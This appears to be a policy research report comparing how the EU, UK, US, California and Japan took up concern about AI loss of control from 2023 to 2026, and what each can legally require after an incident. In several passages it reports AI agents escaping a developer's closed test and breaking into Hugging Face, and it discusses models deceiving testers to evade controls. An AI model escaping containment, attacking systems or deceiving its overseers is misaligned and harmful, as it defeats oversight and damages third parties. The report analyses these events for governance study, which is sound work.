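A cause that was equally present when interest rose and when it fell can't by itself explain the change. The table compares the four explanations with the three turning points.

| Explanation | 2023: interest rises | 2025: interest falls | 2026: interest returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | Old arguments with famous new supporters | Much the same | Much the same, with real incidents to cite |
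| Money and staff | Present | Present | Present |
| Events | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | DeepSeek's success; rising AI revenue | Mythos; the break-in at Hugging Face |
| State interest | British standing; rivalry with China | Rivalry with China; investment | Cyber defence; rivalry with China |

Money and networks can't have been sufficient, because the community still had both in 2025. They may have been necessary, since Japan, where the community is small, took up the concern least. But Japan differs from the others in many other ways.

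The retreat was also only partial. In 2025 the EU published its Code of Practice, California passed SB 53 and the British institute continued to test for loss of control. Members of the community had helped to draft the Code, and one of the community's organisations had sponsored SB 53's predecessor. A concern that is part of a law or an institute's work can survive even when ministers would rather talk about growth. The work that lasted through 2025 may therefore show the community's influence more clearly than politicians' statements that year.

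The most obvious cause of the American reversal is that a different president took office, which none of the four explanations includes. Whittlestone lists changes of government among the possible reasons for the wider loss of interest, along with competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition over AI. France's example shows that elections were not the only cause.

Of these explanations, events best fit the concern's return in 2026, but officials drew their policies from existing ideas and institutions. Obernolte and Trahan had published the FRONTIER Act's safety provisions in June, a month before the break-in. Burnham based his warning largely on a letter from an institute that Sunak had founded three years earlier. The EU already had a law that covered loss of control, and the White House accord used the community's word "alignment".

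Some in the community had planned for this. After the Paris summit, Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* advised colleagues to draft regulations that had no chance at the time, so that they would be ready when an incident revived interest.

Public opinion may also have contributed. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin cites polls in which four in five Americans wanted to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development, and 67 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly. He hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation from the effective altruism movement, and wants Congress to act. Even so, he ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the Democrats' victory in November. The election came too late to explain the July bills, though members of Congress may have sensed the voters' mood beforehand.

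A combination of the explanations fits the dates best. Events largely determined when officials paid attention, the community supplied many of the terms and proposals, and state interests limited what governments would accept. Trump's June order fits this account well, since a model prompted it, earlier testing programmes provided a template, and the result was voluntary and limited to cyberattacks. Sunak's change of mind in 2023 fits less well, because no AI system had caused a disaster and persuasion probably played a larger part. But with only three turning points and four loosely defined causes, many other combinations would fit almost as well.

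### Evidence that could separate them

Much of the research on influence examines what advocates write. *The Stories We Govern By*, by Oldenburg and Papyshev, compares manifestos from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, from Marc Andreessen, an investor who wants faster AI development, and from a research group concerned with present harms. It shows how differently these writers imagine the future, but not whether any official accepted their views.

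Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They also assert that the idea is shaping policy, citing von der Leyen's speech, Bengio's role in drafting the Code, and SB 1047. These are reasonable signs of uptake. The review is less convincing when it treats Elon Musk's alliance with Trump, and Vance's ties to Andreessen and the investor Peter Thiel, as having moved existential risk to the centre of American policymaking. Vance and Trump have both publicly dismissed such worries, so these ties don't show that either man was persuaded.

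Interviews with officials would be more useful, especially if they covered what the officials believed before ChatGPT, whom they consulted afterwards and which proposals they rejected. Nathan and Hyams finished their interviews two years before ChatGPT. Later remarks, such as Romney's, mostly come from hearings, press releases and anonymous sources, and the speakers have reasons to present a decision in a particular way.

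To test whether the fellowships influenced legislation, researchers could compare the bills a senator sponsored before and after a Horizon fellow arrived with those of similar senators who had none. They would need to account for the fact that a senator who already worries about AI is more likely to want a fellow. Hawley would be a useful case because Politico named no Horizon fellow in his office, yet he co-wrote one of the strictest bills with Blumenthal, who had one.

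The best evidence would be officials' own papers. If British files from spring 2023 showed that ministers first wanted an international role and then settled on AI safety, that would suggest state interest was the cause. Briefings that drew their case from Hogarth's article or the public letters would suggest that ministers were persuaded by argument. British departments normally hand over their records after 20 years, so these are due in 2043. The public can request Biden's presidential papers from January 2030, though some may stay closed until 2037. The US Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress, so the files of the senators who employed Horizon fellows may never become public.

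## Why Japan took up less of it

Experts advising a Japanese ministry named loss of control as a risk in 2017, but the national plans of December 2025 and July 2026 were mostly about other dangers. Observers have attributed this to Japan's culture, legal system, civil service and economy, and to the small size of its AI safety community. These explanations can be tested against events in 2026, when the government responded to the threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks within weeks but did not treat loss of control as a separate problem until the autumn.

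### Friendly robots and animism

Hiroki Habuka, a lawyer who used to work on digital policy at the economy ministry, gives a cultural explanation in CSIS's *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025). He says Japanese people know robots as friends from manga and animation. This may come from animism, the belief that spirits live in animals, trees and even stones, and he asks why they could not live in computers too.

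Habuka was explaining why Japan promotes AI so strongly. CSIS's paper on Japan's governance strategy goes further and claims that Japan prefers guidance to binding law mainly because it does not share Western anxiety about AGI. The paper distinguishes the harms a technology is already causing from the fear that AI will develop into AGI and threaten humanity's survival. That fear can lead a society to regulate developers before anything has gone wrong. The paper argues that hardly anyone in Japan discusses such rules because Japanese people feel less of this fear.

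Takahiro Anno, who leads the opposition party Team Mirai, agrees about the public mood, saying in The New York Times' *The AI Evangelists on a mission to shake up Japan* (2026) that "Japanese people do not fear AI." He thinks that some people in the West picture the killer cyborg of *The Terminator*, while people in Japan are more likely to think of Doraemon, a cuddly robotic cat from manga. But it is easy to pick examples from fiction that suit the argument, and there are Japanese counterexamples, including Anno's own thriller about someone held captive in a self-driving car.

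A more serious weakness of the animism explanation is that religious tradition changes too slowly to explain why Japan's interest rose and fell, though it might explain why that interest was usually low. The ruling party outlined rules for the most capable models in 2024, the government dropped the idea within a year, and officials were drafting such rules again in November 2026.

Affection for robots is also compatible with taking superintelligence very seriously. Shoka Kadoi, a participant in the Japanese alignment network ALIGN, expressed hope on LessWrong for a friendly relationship with AI and connected this hope with Japan's animist and polytheist background. The same post promotes "Post-Singularity Symbiosis", a field of research that Hiroshi Yamakawa, Yusuke Hayashi and Yoshinori Okamoto proposed to study how humanity could adapt and survive in a world where a superintelligence has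 the dominant influence. The Japan Times describes a Japanese researcher who similarly argues that AI safety should aim at partnership between people and machines. Culture seems to affect which remedy these researchers look for more than whether they see a danger.

### What the surveys measure

Polls discussed in the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* are evidence against the idea that Japanese people are unusually relaxed about AI. The paper relies mainly on a 2024 survey by the research firm Ipsos of more than 23,000 adults in 32 countries, including about 1,000 in Japan. The Japanese respondents had little confidence that AI would improve their lives or their society. Their answers were similar to those in several Western countries and much more pessimistic than those elsewhere in Asia, whereas the CSIS paper had suggested that Japanese views of AI risk might resemble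 those in China and India.

However, the survey results the foundation discusses cover expected benefits, jobs and trust, not AGI. The foundation suggests that the pessimism comes from a bleak economic outlook, low trust in government and business, and little experience of using AI. People who fear losing their jobs to AI may never have thought about human extinction, and those who expect AI to be of little use may even find it hard to imagine it as dangerous.

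The foundation also reports that around 70 percent of the population wants stricter regulation of AI development, a figure from a Kyodo News poll in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. The common worries it lists are about personal data, false information, copyright and the effect on students' thinking.

The surveys therefore count against the CSIS paper's claim that the Japanese are more optimistic than Westerners about AI's effects on society, but they do not test its claim that the Japanese worry less about AGI. To test that, pollsters would have to ask people in several countries the same question about losing control of AI.

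Public opinion may not have determined policy anyway. Two years after most people in that poll asked for stricter rules, parliament passed an AI law without penalties. The foundation gives the example of the national identity card, which the government kept promoting despite persistent public criticism.

### Legal obstacles and short postings

CSIS's paper also says that precautionary regulation is "quite difficult to enact in the Japanese legal system", but gives little explanation. A working group that the Cabinet Office set up in October 2026 to review the AI Act discussed two problems, according to the summary of the minutes in 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). The Act lets the government study cases in which AI has already infringed people's rights, and one member asked whether the government could demand reports when there was only a risk of infringement.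 Another comment was that industry-specific laws apply close to the point of use, so no rules cover the development of models or experiments with them. Loss of control could well begin during those stages.

Ministers can ask parliament to close these gaps. The group first met on 28 October, and on 11 November officials showed it a draft that included legal duties, reports to the government and penalties. Drafting a law is much easier than passing one, but the speed suggests that a lack of political will had been a bigger obstacle than the legal system.

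The shortage of expertise is harder to fix. Civil servants in Japan generally stay for life, and CSIS found few who understood AI technology outside the communications and economy ministries. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates national strategy, borrows staff from those ministries for short periods, and they take what they have learned with them when they leave. The communications ministry's advisers had studied controllability in 2017, but the Cabinet Office was in charge of the later national plans, so this turnover could help explain why Japan's early interest faded. But there is no direct evidence that the concern was lost this way.

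The Japan AI Safety Institute has a similar problem. *Case for funding AI safety in Japan*, a post by Esa Koskinen, reports that the institute had 31 staff in April 2026, some of whom also held other posts, and that many were on loan from companies and ministries. Koskinen is the volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo, which was seeking donations, so the post is partly advocacy. Money no longer seems to be the institute's main constraint, since by the post's figures the supplementary budget gave it ¥380 million in the 2024 fiscal year and ¥8.8 billion, or about $56 million, in the next. The institute had still published no evaluation of a frontier model. Without such work, it could tell ministers little from its own research about whether a model might deceive the people testing it.

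### Labour shortages and foreign models

Japan's population is ageing and shrinking, and Habuka calls AI an essential tool for maintaining productivity. In its July 2026 plan, the Cabinet Office expected large benefits from AI "precisely because" the country is short of workers. But companies have been slow to adopt it. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation cites an OECD survey in which about 19 percent of Japanese employees used AI at work, compared with 30 to 55 percent in the other countries with comparable data. The Cabinet Office wrote that by 2025 Japan had fallen further behind other growing countries in both AI use and private investment.

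Officials therefore had good reason to treat caution as the greater risk. In June 2026 a minister defended a bill despite some opposition parties' worries about possible data breaches, saying that Japan "can't afford to fall behind", according to The Star's *At risk of becoming an ‘AI colony’* (2026).

This is a better explanation of why Japan promotes AI than of why its plans said so little about loss of control. A country that wants AI agents in its hospitals and factories has more to lose if people can't stop them. Britain also wanted economic growth from AI, but its government still set up a testing institute.

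Japan has no developer at the frontier, which might explain more. Companies such as Sakana AI and NTT build models, but ministers depend on American companies for the most capable ones. Masaaki Taira, who leads the ruling party's work on cybersecurity, says in Jiji Press' *Japan’s Mythos Response “Must Involve Big Tech”* (2026) that Japan needs the American companies to help it deal with Claude Mythos. In late May 2026, the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, welcomed OpenAI's offer to give some Japanese financial institutions access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI made the offer in coordination with the American government, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026). Japan's government might hesitate to threaten these companies with fines while it needs their help.

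The EU also relies on American models, though, and it wrote the strictest law of the four. Its larger market is harder for companies to avoid. Members of the Japanese working group worried about this difference. One comment was that if Japan could not enforce its rules abroad, the burden would fall on Japanese companies alone.

Because Japan has no frontier developer, it also has few people who have worked on the most capable models and can warn ministers about them. Rishi Sunak could invite the head of a London-based laboratory to Downing Street, while a Japanese prime minister has to rely on visiting executives, foreign institutes and the press.

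### A community of volunteers

The AI safety community began organising late in Japan. Koskinen dates the first gatherings to 2018, but says they became regular only after the founding of AI Safety Tokyo in January 2023. That March, the British company Conjecture and a Japanese partner, Araya, organised the first Japan AI Alignment Conference to introduce Japanese researchers to the problem of controlling AI. By then the British government had named the risk in a national strategy. ALIGN held its founding symposium later still, and Kadoi describes it as a place where researchers discuss existential risk mainly in Japanese.

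Koskinen writes that AI risks, especially existential ones, are "almost unheard of" among Japanese politicians and the general public, and that decision-makers who want to learn more can't find enough material in Japanese. Most of the groups depend on volunteers. People close to Koskinen had applied for 20 to 25 grants that year and won only tiny ones for venue fees. Koskinen also knew roughly a dozen people who had come to Japan from abroad, done research for six months, failed to find funding and left the field.

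Koskinen estimated that the groups needed about $2.1 million for 2027, very little compared with Open Philanthropy's grants to the whole field. Japan also had no equivalent of the Horizon fellowships in Washington. But the community's small size may be a result of Japan's position as well as a cause, because donors who want to influence the companies building the most capable models have less reason to spend money in Tokyo.

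Koskinen may also exaggerate how little politicians know. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind spoke to the Liberal Democratic Party before it published its AI proposals in April 2026, so lack of awareness can't be the whole explanation.

Other participants in Japan blame *sontaku* (忖度), the habit of anticipating what superiors want and not contradicting them. Some also think people there prefer concrete problems to abstract arguments. That preference would be hard to measure, but if they are right, a real incident would raise concern more than years of theory would.

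### Japanese politicians and investors who gave warnings

On 1 October 2026 the Japanese Communist Party's members of parliament asked the government to act against the risk that frontier AI would escape human control and do catastrophic damage to society. They wanted Japan to press the United States, China and other countries to pause or ban the development of frontier AI, and to seek a treaty with international monitoring. They also asked for an independent domestic body to assess whether people could control the most advanced systems. They listed job losses, deepfakes, copyright and the environmental effects of data centres as a second group of dangers.

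This is much closer to the AI safety community's position than anything in the national plans. As evidence, the party cited unexpected cyberattacks carried out by AI and warnings from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. It did not mention any Japanese scientists. The party is small and in opposition, so its demand suggests that the argument had reached parliament, but not that it had much support there.

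Three days later Masayoshi Son, the head of the technology investor SoftBank, spoke in Kyoto beside Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Mint reports that Son said superintelligence could become "super dangerous" in the wrong hands and that countries should stop fighting one another and work together to control powerful models. He also called on governments to regulate the technology, according to Business Today's *Superintelligence could turn 'super dangerous' says SoftBank's Masayoshi Son*.

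Son gave this warning even though SoftBank has put nearly $65 billion into OpenAI and he would lose a great deal if governments stopped its work. He did not ask them to stop it, and he repeated his forecast that AI and learning machines would account for at least 20 percent of the world economy by 2040. His phrase "in the wrong hands" suggests that he was thinking at least partly of misuse, a concern closer to the Japanese government's priorities than the Communist Party's demand is.

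### Cyberattacks in spring, loss of control in autumn

On 12 May 2026, five weeks after the release of Claude Mythos Preview, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told her ministers to take cybersecurity measures as soon as possible, according to Jiji Press' *Japan's Takaichi Urges Govt to Take Cybersecurity Measures*. Two days later, the financial regulator met the central bank, the stock exchange's owner, the three largest banks and Anthropic's Japanese office. Anno criticised the government that day for being slow, according to Adnkronos' *Responding to Mythos “Race Against Time”* (2026). Adnkronos' *Japan Raises Concerns over Advanced AI, Urges Measures* (2026) reports that by 18 May the government had a package that included stronger defences for 15 key infrastructure sectors.

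The response to loss of control took longer. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and the working group on the AI Act first met more than three months later. According to 日本時事新聞, the papers that set up the group refer to growing concern that people could misuse highly capable AI or that it could behave in unexpected ways, with grave danger to life. On 9 November Takaichi used the term "loss of control" at the Paris meeting and mentioned the review of the law. Japan now had a domestic policy with loss of control as a stated reason. That put it on the third step of the scale of uptake, a placement that had previously depended on the G7 code.

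It is less clear whether the new law would require companies to prevent loss of control. Under the 11 November draft, legal duties would apply only to AI above a certain level of capability, and only for "specified risks". A week later, officials outlined duties for providers of AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, according to 日本時事新聞. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, a Jiji Press article on the 27 November outline, mentions only cyberattacks.

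Two other accounts give loss of control as a reason for the bill. A Chinese summary of a Kyodo report says the bill is meant to deal with threats such as AI that behaves unexpectedly and runs out of control. The South Korean broadcaster SBS, citing the newspaper *Mainichi*, says the government wanted penalties for companies that refuse to correct a model that has become uncontrollable or that people are using for cyberterrorism. All these accounts may be right if loss of control is one reason for the bill but not one of the risks it specifies.

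The events of the spring can't show which explanation is right, because most of the explanations predict that Japan would react faster to cyberattacks. If Japanese people fear criminals more than machines, their government would too. The shortage of specialists also fits, because banks, the police and regulators already knew how to deal with hackers, while no ministry was responsible for loss of control. The small safety community was no handicap, because understanding why hackers threaten banks didn't require alignment researchers. And ministers who wanted companies to adopt AI had more reason to protect those companies' networks than to restrict the models.

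The events of the autumn are better evidence of the causes. Japan's religious traditions, labour shortage and civil service changed little between July and November, but by November the Prime Minister was talking about loss of control and officials were drafting penalties. The incidents and most of the prominent warnings had come from abroad. This fits both the view that Japanese people respond to concrete cases and the view that Japan's government tends to follow its partners.

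Habuka called the rules proposed in 2024 an exception to Japan's usual policy and thought that developments in the EU, the United States and other allied countries had probably influenced them. In 2026 the working group's first set of papers compared the compute thresholds in European and Californian law. Japan also stayed out of the Paris Call, as the United States and the EU did. If Japan tends to follow its partners, that would explain both its changes of direction and its generally lower uptake, because it would usually act after they did.

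It is hard to tell whether Japan was imitating foreign governments or responding to the same incidents, because those governments raised the alarm in the same months. The bill may be a better test. If ministers now ask parliament for penalties while the United States still has no binding federal AI law, Japan can't mainly be imitating the United States.

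## Whether attention to long-term risk displaced present harms

Critics say that attention to long-term risk led officials to neglect harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions about loans and policing. The evidence partly supports this complaint. Long-term risk took up most of one British summit and influenced how Britain spent money on AI safety. But the EU regulated present harms and systemic risk in the same law, and experiments have not found consistent evidence that warnings of extinction make the public care less about present harms.

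### The complaint and its premises

In June 2023, four weeks after the extinction statement, *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price quotes from it in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). The editors compared talk of extinction to "a magician's sleight of hand" that draws attention away from the real issues. They thought the idea of an all-powerful machine helped technology companies because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

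More than 100 organisations and experts wrote to Rishi Sunak two days before the Bletchley Park summit. The signatories included Amnesty International and the TUC, Britain's trade union federation. Cantwell-Corn reports in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) that they called the summit "a closed door event" preoccupied with remote risks from systems whose makers wanted to shape the rules. They wrote that AI was already harming millions of people, for instance when an algorithm fired a worker or a lender judged an applicant by postcode.

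In September 2025, the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch published a more philosophical version of the argument that concern about long-term risk distracts from present harms. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but object to longtermism, which they define as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made now. They argue that treating speculative disasters as calculable moves attention and resources "away from AI's concrete harms today toward imagined catastrophes tomorrow". They add that companies can use safety research to look responsible while avoiding accountability for immediate harms.

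The full complaint has four premises:

1. Officials have limited attention, so time spent on one risk is lost to others.
2. Speculative risks took a share of that attention.
3. Harms that AI already causes received less as a result.
4. Large developers gained.

To show that long-term risk displaced present harms, a critic needs evidence that the attention it received would otherwise have gone to those harms. If ministers would otherwise have spent the two days of the Bletchley Park summit on defence or the health service, for example, the summit did not divert attention from the victims of biased software.

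### Is official attention fixed?

Some of the attention officials give to AI is zero-sum. The British government limited its summit to about 100 participants, so inviting a laboratory left one fewer place for groups such as trade unions. But the total attention officials give to AI can grow. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, warned researchers against treating policymakers' attention as a zero-sum good. They thought the conflict between near-term and long-term work was exaggerated, and that a public quarrel could make both sides lose influence. They cited nanotechnology, where a dispute in 2003 left the public with a caricature of the field.

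Stix and Maas suggested that the two camps support the same policies for different reasons, an arrangement constitutional lawyers call an "incompletely theorized agreement". Something like this happened in 2023, when both the Future of Life Institute and critics of the extinction argument campaigned for the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose AI.

Official interest in long-term risk fell in 2025, but there is little sign that present harms gained attention, as they should have if the two concerns competed for a fixed amount of it. Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order ended its measures on discrimination along with its reporting duties. The British government said that its renamed institute would not work on bias. The European Commission proposed loosening its digital rules, which *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) attributes to geopolitical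 competition. In these cases, officials seem to have put keeping up with other countries ahead of both concerns. This is evidence against a simple trade-off, but many other things changed that year, so it can't rule out smaller ones.

### How speculative the risk is

AlgorithmWatch objects to how longtermists calculate the value of policies. If extinction would prevent a trillion future lives, a policy that cut its probability by one in a million would count as saving a million lives and outweigh almost any reform of lending or policing. Loi and colleagues argue that the probabilities are personal judgements and that rights and dignity can't be included in the calculation. They also think such models leave out slower routes to disaster, in which human rights violations weaken democracy until states can no longer cooperate against existential threats.

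Price's case for paying attention to unlikely catastrophes does not depend on counting future generations. He argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can ignore it. He notes that commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and proposes that figure as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. Even a one in 10 million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths. The comparison is loose, because it is unclear what would count as one flight in AI development, but British officials reasoned similarly in their 2023 white paper.

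Price's rule is a good reason to have somebody study the risk, but it does not determine how many civil servants should do so and how many should investigate biased software. Price accepts that money and time are limited, and recommends one community that works on both problems.

The incidents of 2026 weakened the charge that loss of control is purely speculative, because a small and temporary failure of control is now a present harm. *Nature*'s editors had contrasted existential risks with "actual risks" three years before OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face.

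The claim that AI could cause human extinction goes much further. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) identifies an intelligence explosion, superintelligence and lethal misalignment as the three links in the usual argument. The break-in is relevant to misalignment, because the agents did something nobody had told them to do. But OpenAI contained them, so the episode doesn't show that people couldn't recover from a worse failure, and it isn't evidence that superintelligence is coming.

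The day after the extinction statement, critics asked in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) whether the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If so, they argued, the industry leaders who signed should have shut down their data centres at once. The challenge is fair when aimed at executives who sign such a statement and carry on as before, but it is weaker against governments, because preparing for a distant danger can be urgent if the preparation takes years.

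### What warnings of extinction do to public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such narratives distract the public from present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. They registered their hypotheses in advance and balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

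Three groups of participants each saw five headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about existential risks from AI, another's were about its immediate risks, and the third's were about its benefits. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. A fourth group saw no headlines. All four groups then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

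Participants who read the headlines about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing such risks, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second study, participants who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the distraction claim predicts, but after a statistical adjustment this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. In the larger third study, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Throughout, people thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones.

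The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in concluding from this that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes herself said, in a University of Zurich press release, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. The participants read a handful of headlines once, and the rating scales let them report concern about every risk at the same time, whereas a minister with one bill to propose has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

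Talk of extinction may have had little influence on the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the theme that mobilised people least in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children worked best. They also report that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. They campaign to reduce catastrophic risk, so the result was awkward for their cause. But they also note that when the public ranks an issue low, elites and institutions largely decide policy. If so, experiments on the public are a poor guide to what governments neglect.

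### What the European experts worried about

The survey by Ojanen and colleagues comes somewhat closer to sampling the people who shape policy. They used a Policy Delphi, a multi-round questionnaire meant to bring out disagreements among experts. In April 2024 they invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, companies and EU institutions. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 answered the second, for a total of 29 different people.

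In the first round, 22 experts rated AI's effects on society over the next two decades. Eight (36 percent) expected the effects to be transformative, and four (18 percent) expected the risks to be extreme, the highest point on each scale. At least half chose "significant", one step lower, on both scales. The question did not define extreme risk as extinction, so the four may have meant something else.

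The experts could also pick up to three risks to democratic societies. Twelve chose the concentration of power in AI companies, ten chose disinformation, nine chose bias and discrimination, and five chose the safety and security of advanced systems. The question's mention of democracy probably led more of them to choose political harms. In the second round, however, the typical respondent disagreed that international cooperation should concentrate on frontier safety. One respondent called safety talk "partly reductive" but thought it could make cooperation possible.

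A year after the extinction statement, these experts were still mostly worried about things other than extinction. Only about one in nine of those invited answered the first round, and only five of those who answered were policymakers, so the survey can't establish what European officials in general thought. It also predates the incidents of 2026.

### One European law and one British summit

The AI Act is the best evidence that a legislature can deal with both long-term risks and present harms, since legislators added duties for the most capable models without dropping the rules on uses such as hiring and policing. The dispute over those models took up negotiating time in late 2023, and nobody can tell how negotiators would otherwise have used it. Legislators had practical reasons for later delaying the rules on high-risk uses, although the delay looks like displacement. The law that delayed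 them also added bans aimed at a present harm, sexual images made without people's consent.

A trade-off is more likely in enforcement, where staff are scarce. When Ojanen and colleagues asked what would keep the Act effective as technology changed, two-thirds of those who answered rated sufficient enforcement resources as "very important", the highest rating. But the Commission supervises general-purpose models while national authorities handle most high-risk uses, so the two tasks don't depend on the same officials.

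The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants, says that the 2023 summit would focus on misuse and loss of control. The government left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international bodies and to domestic policy because it did not want to duplicate existing work. According to the government's statement from the chair, participants did discuss wider effects on society, but they considered misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing".

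The UK government's excuse is more convincing for international work than for domestic policy. One of the bodies it named was the Council of Europe, whose convention on AI and human rights is binding, whereas the summit declarations on long-term risk are not. In the UK, the government left bias to existing regulators, while the taskforce it had given £100 million became an institute for severe risks. No new body of similar size works on discrimination. This is the clearest sign of displacement in any of the four jurisdictions. But critics would still have to show that ministers would have spent the money on bias if they had not been worried about frontier AI, and the first announcement of the funding was as much about competitiveness.

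Critics also disagree about what officials neglected. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee thought fears of extinction were exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers. The nearer dangers the committee listed were cyberattacks, terrorist content, disinformation and child sexual exploitation material. Cyberattacks were on the summit's agenda, so the committee had less reason to object than the trade unions did.

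### What developers gained

Companies benefited from the word "frontier". The industry's Frontier Model Forum defined frontier models as ones that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. Read literally, this excludes every model already on sale. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the term "excludes the existing models from governance, regulation, and attention". The British government also included models that match the most advanced ones, which answers part of his objection, but it has imposed no duties on their developers.

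The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both address loss of control, and both put extra duties on large developers. This suggests that talk of extinction did not generally weaken regulation, although *Nature*'s editors feared it would. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, and technology executives lobbied Trump against even a voluntary review of new models. Companies do not usually resist measures that serve them, although they may welcome publicity about powerful AI while opposing the rules that follow.

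Other critics fear that the leading companies would gain from too much regulation rather than too little, because strict licensing would protect them from competitors. The laws passed so far mostly avoid this by exempting smaller developers from their heaviest duties.

Loi and colleagues argue that extinction is a convenient risk for companies because it doesn't threaten their profits: either AI stays under control, or everyone dies and profits no longer matter. They overlook the cost of precautions. A company that has to delay a model, pay auditors or keep a system offline loses money long before any extinction could happen. The argument works much better against voluntary commitments, which a company can drop when they become expensive.

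### The complaint that alarm slows adoption

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, makes a different objection in *Jumping on the Bletchley Declaration’s Existential AI Risk Bandwagon Hurts the US*. He argues that governments endorsed a speculative fear at Bletchley Park and that doing so would undermine support for a useful technology. He asks why policymakers would fund advances in AI if those might bring a catastrophe closer. He also notes that no similarly high-level summit had discussed how AI could improve health or education.

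Castro worries that patients and students will miss out on benefits, which is also a loss in the present, rather than that present harms will lose attention. But governments did not respond as he feared. Biden's officials told the armed forces to adopt AI faster while asking for tests of dangerous models. Von der Leyen, who had read out the extinction statement in 2023, announced an initiative to mobilise €200 billion for European AI in 2025. The summits in Paris and New Delhi gave much more attention to the uses of AI, as Castro had wanted.

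Castro's prediction also conflicts with that of *Nature*'s editors, who thought that talk of all-powerful machines attracts investment. Castro thought it would deter governments. Both could be partly right if such talk excites investors in the largest developers but makes hospitals and schools hesitate to buy their products.

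## What each government can require when a developer loses control of a model

If AI agents escaped a developer's closed test environment and attacked another company, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026, officials would want to know whether the developer had tested for this, what happened and whether the model is still dangerous. In early December 2026, only the European Commission had legal powers to pursue all three questions and to fine a developer that refused to answer. California could pursue some of these questions. The national governments of the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan depended largely on the developer's cooperation.

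The table shows the law at that time for a large developer whose models are on sale in every jurisdiction.

| Question | EU | UK | US (federal) | California | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must it test for this beforehand? | Yes, if the model has systemic risk | No | No | Partly: it must publish a safety framework and follow it | No, guidance only |
| Must it report the event? | Yes, to the AI Office, within five days under the Code | No | No | Possibly, to the Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | No |
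| Can officials inspect the model? | Yes | With consent | With consent | No | With consent |
| Can they stop its training or sale? | Sale, but not training | No | Sale to foreigners, through export controls | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None | None, except for breaking export controls | $1 million per violation | None |

General laws also apply, so the victim can sue and the police can investigate. But hacking offences usually require a person who intended the break-in, and in this case there may not be one.

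### Testing and reporting

The European answers are uncertain because they may depend on whether the agents run on a model that is already on sale. The developer of a model on sale clearly has to evaluate it and report serious incidents. A Commission official said after the attack that the Act does not apply during testing. If that is right, the developer of an unreleased model would have to report the escape but might have had no duty to test for it.

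Another European law, the Cyber Resilience Act, might produce a report sooner, though not necessarily from the AI developer. Manufacturers must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products, and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* gives 11 September 2026 as the start date for these duties, two months after the attack on Hugging Face. The manufacturer could be the victim or one of its suppliers. Its report would help officials repair the damage, but it may not know that the attacker was an AI agent.

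California's SB 53 defines a reportable incident more narrowly than its summary suggests. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get round their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that its agents were in a hacking test and that an attack on one company did not make a catastrophe more likely. The state could answer that the test was not meant to provoke deception. A court might have to decide, and until then whether a company reports would depend on how cautious it is.

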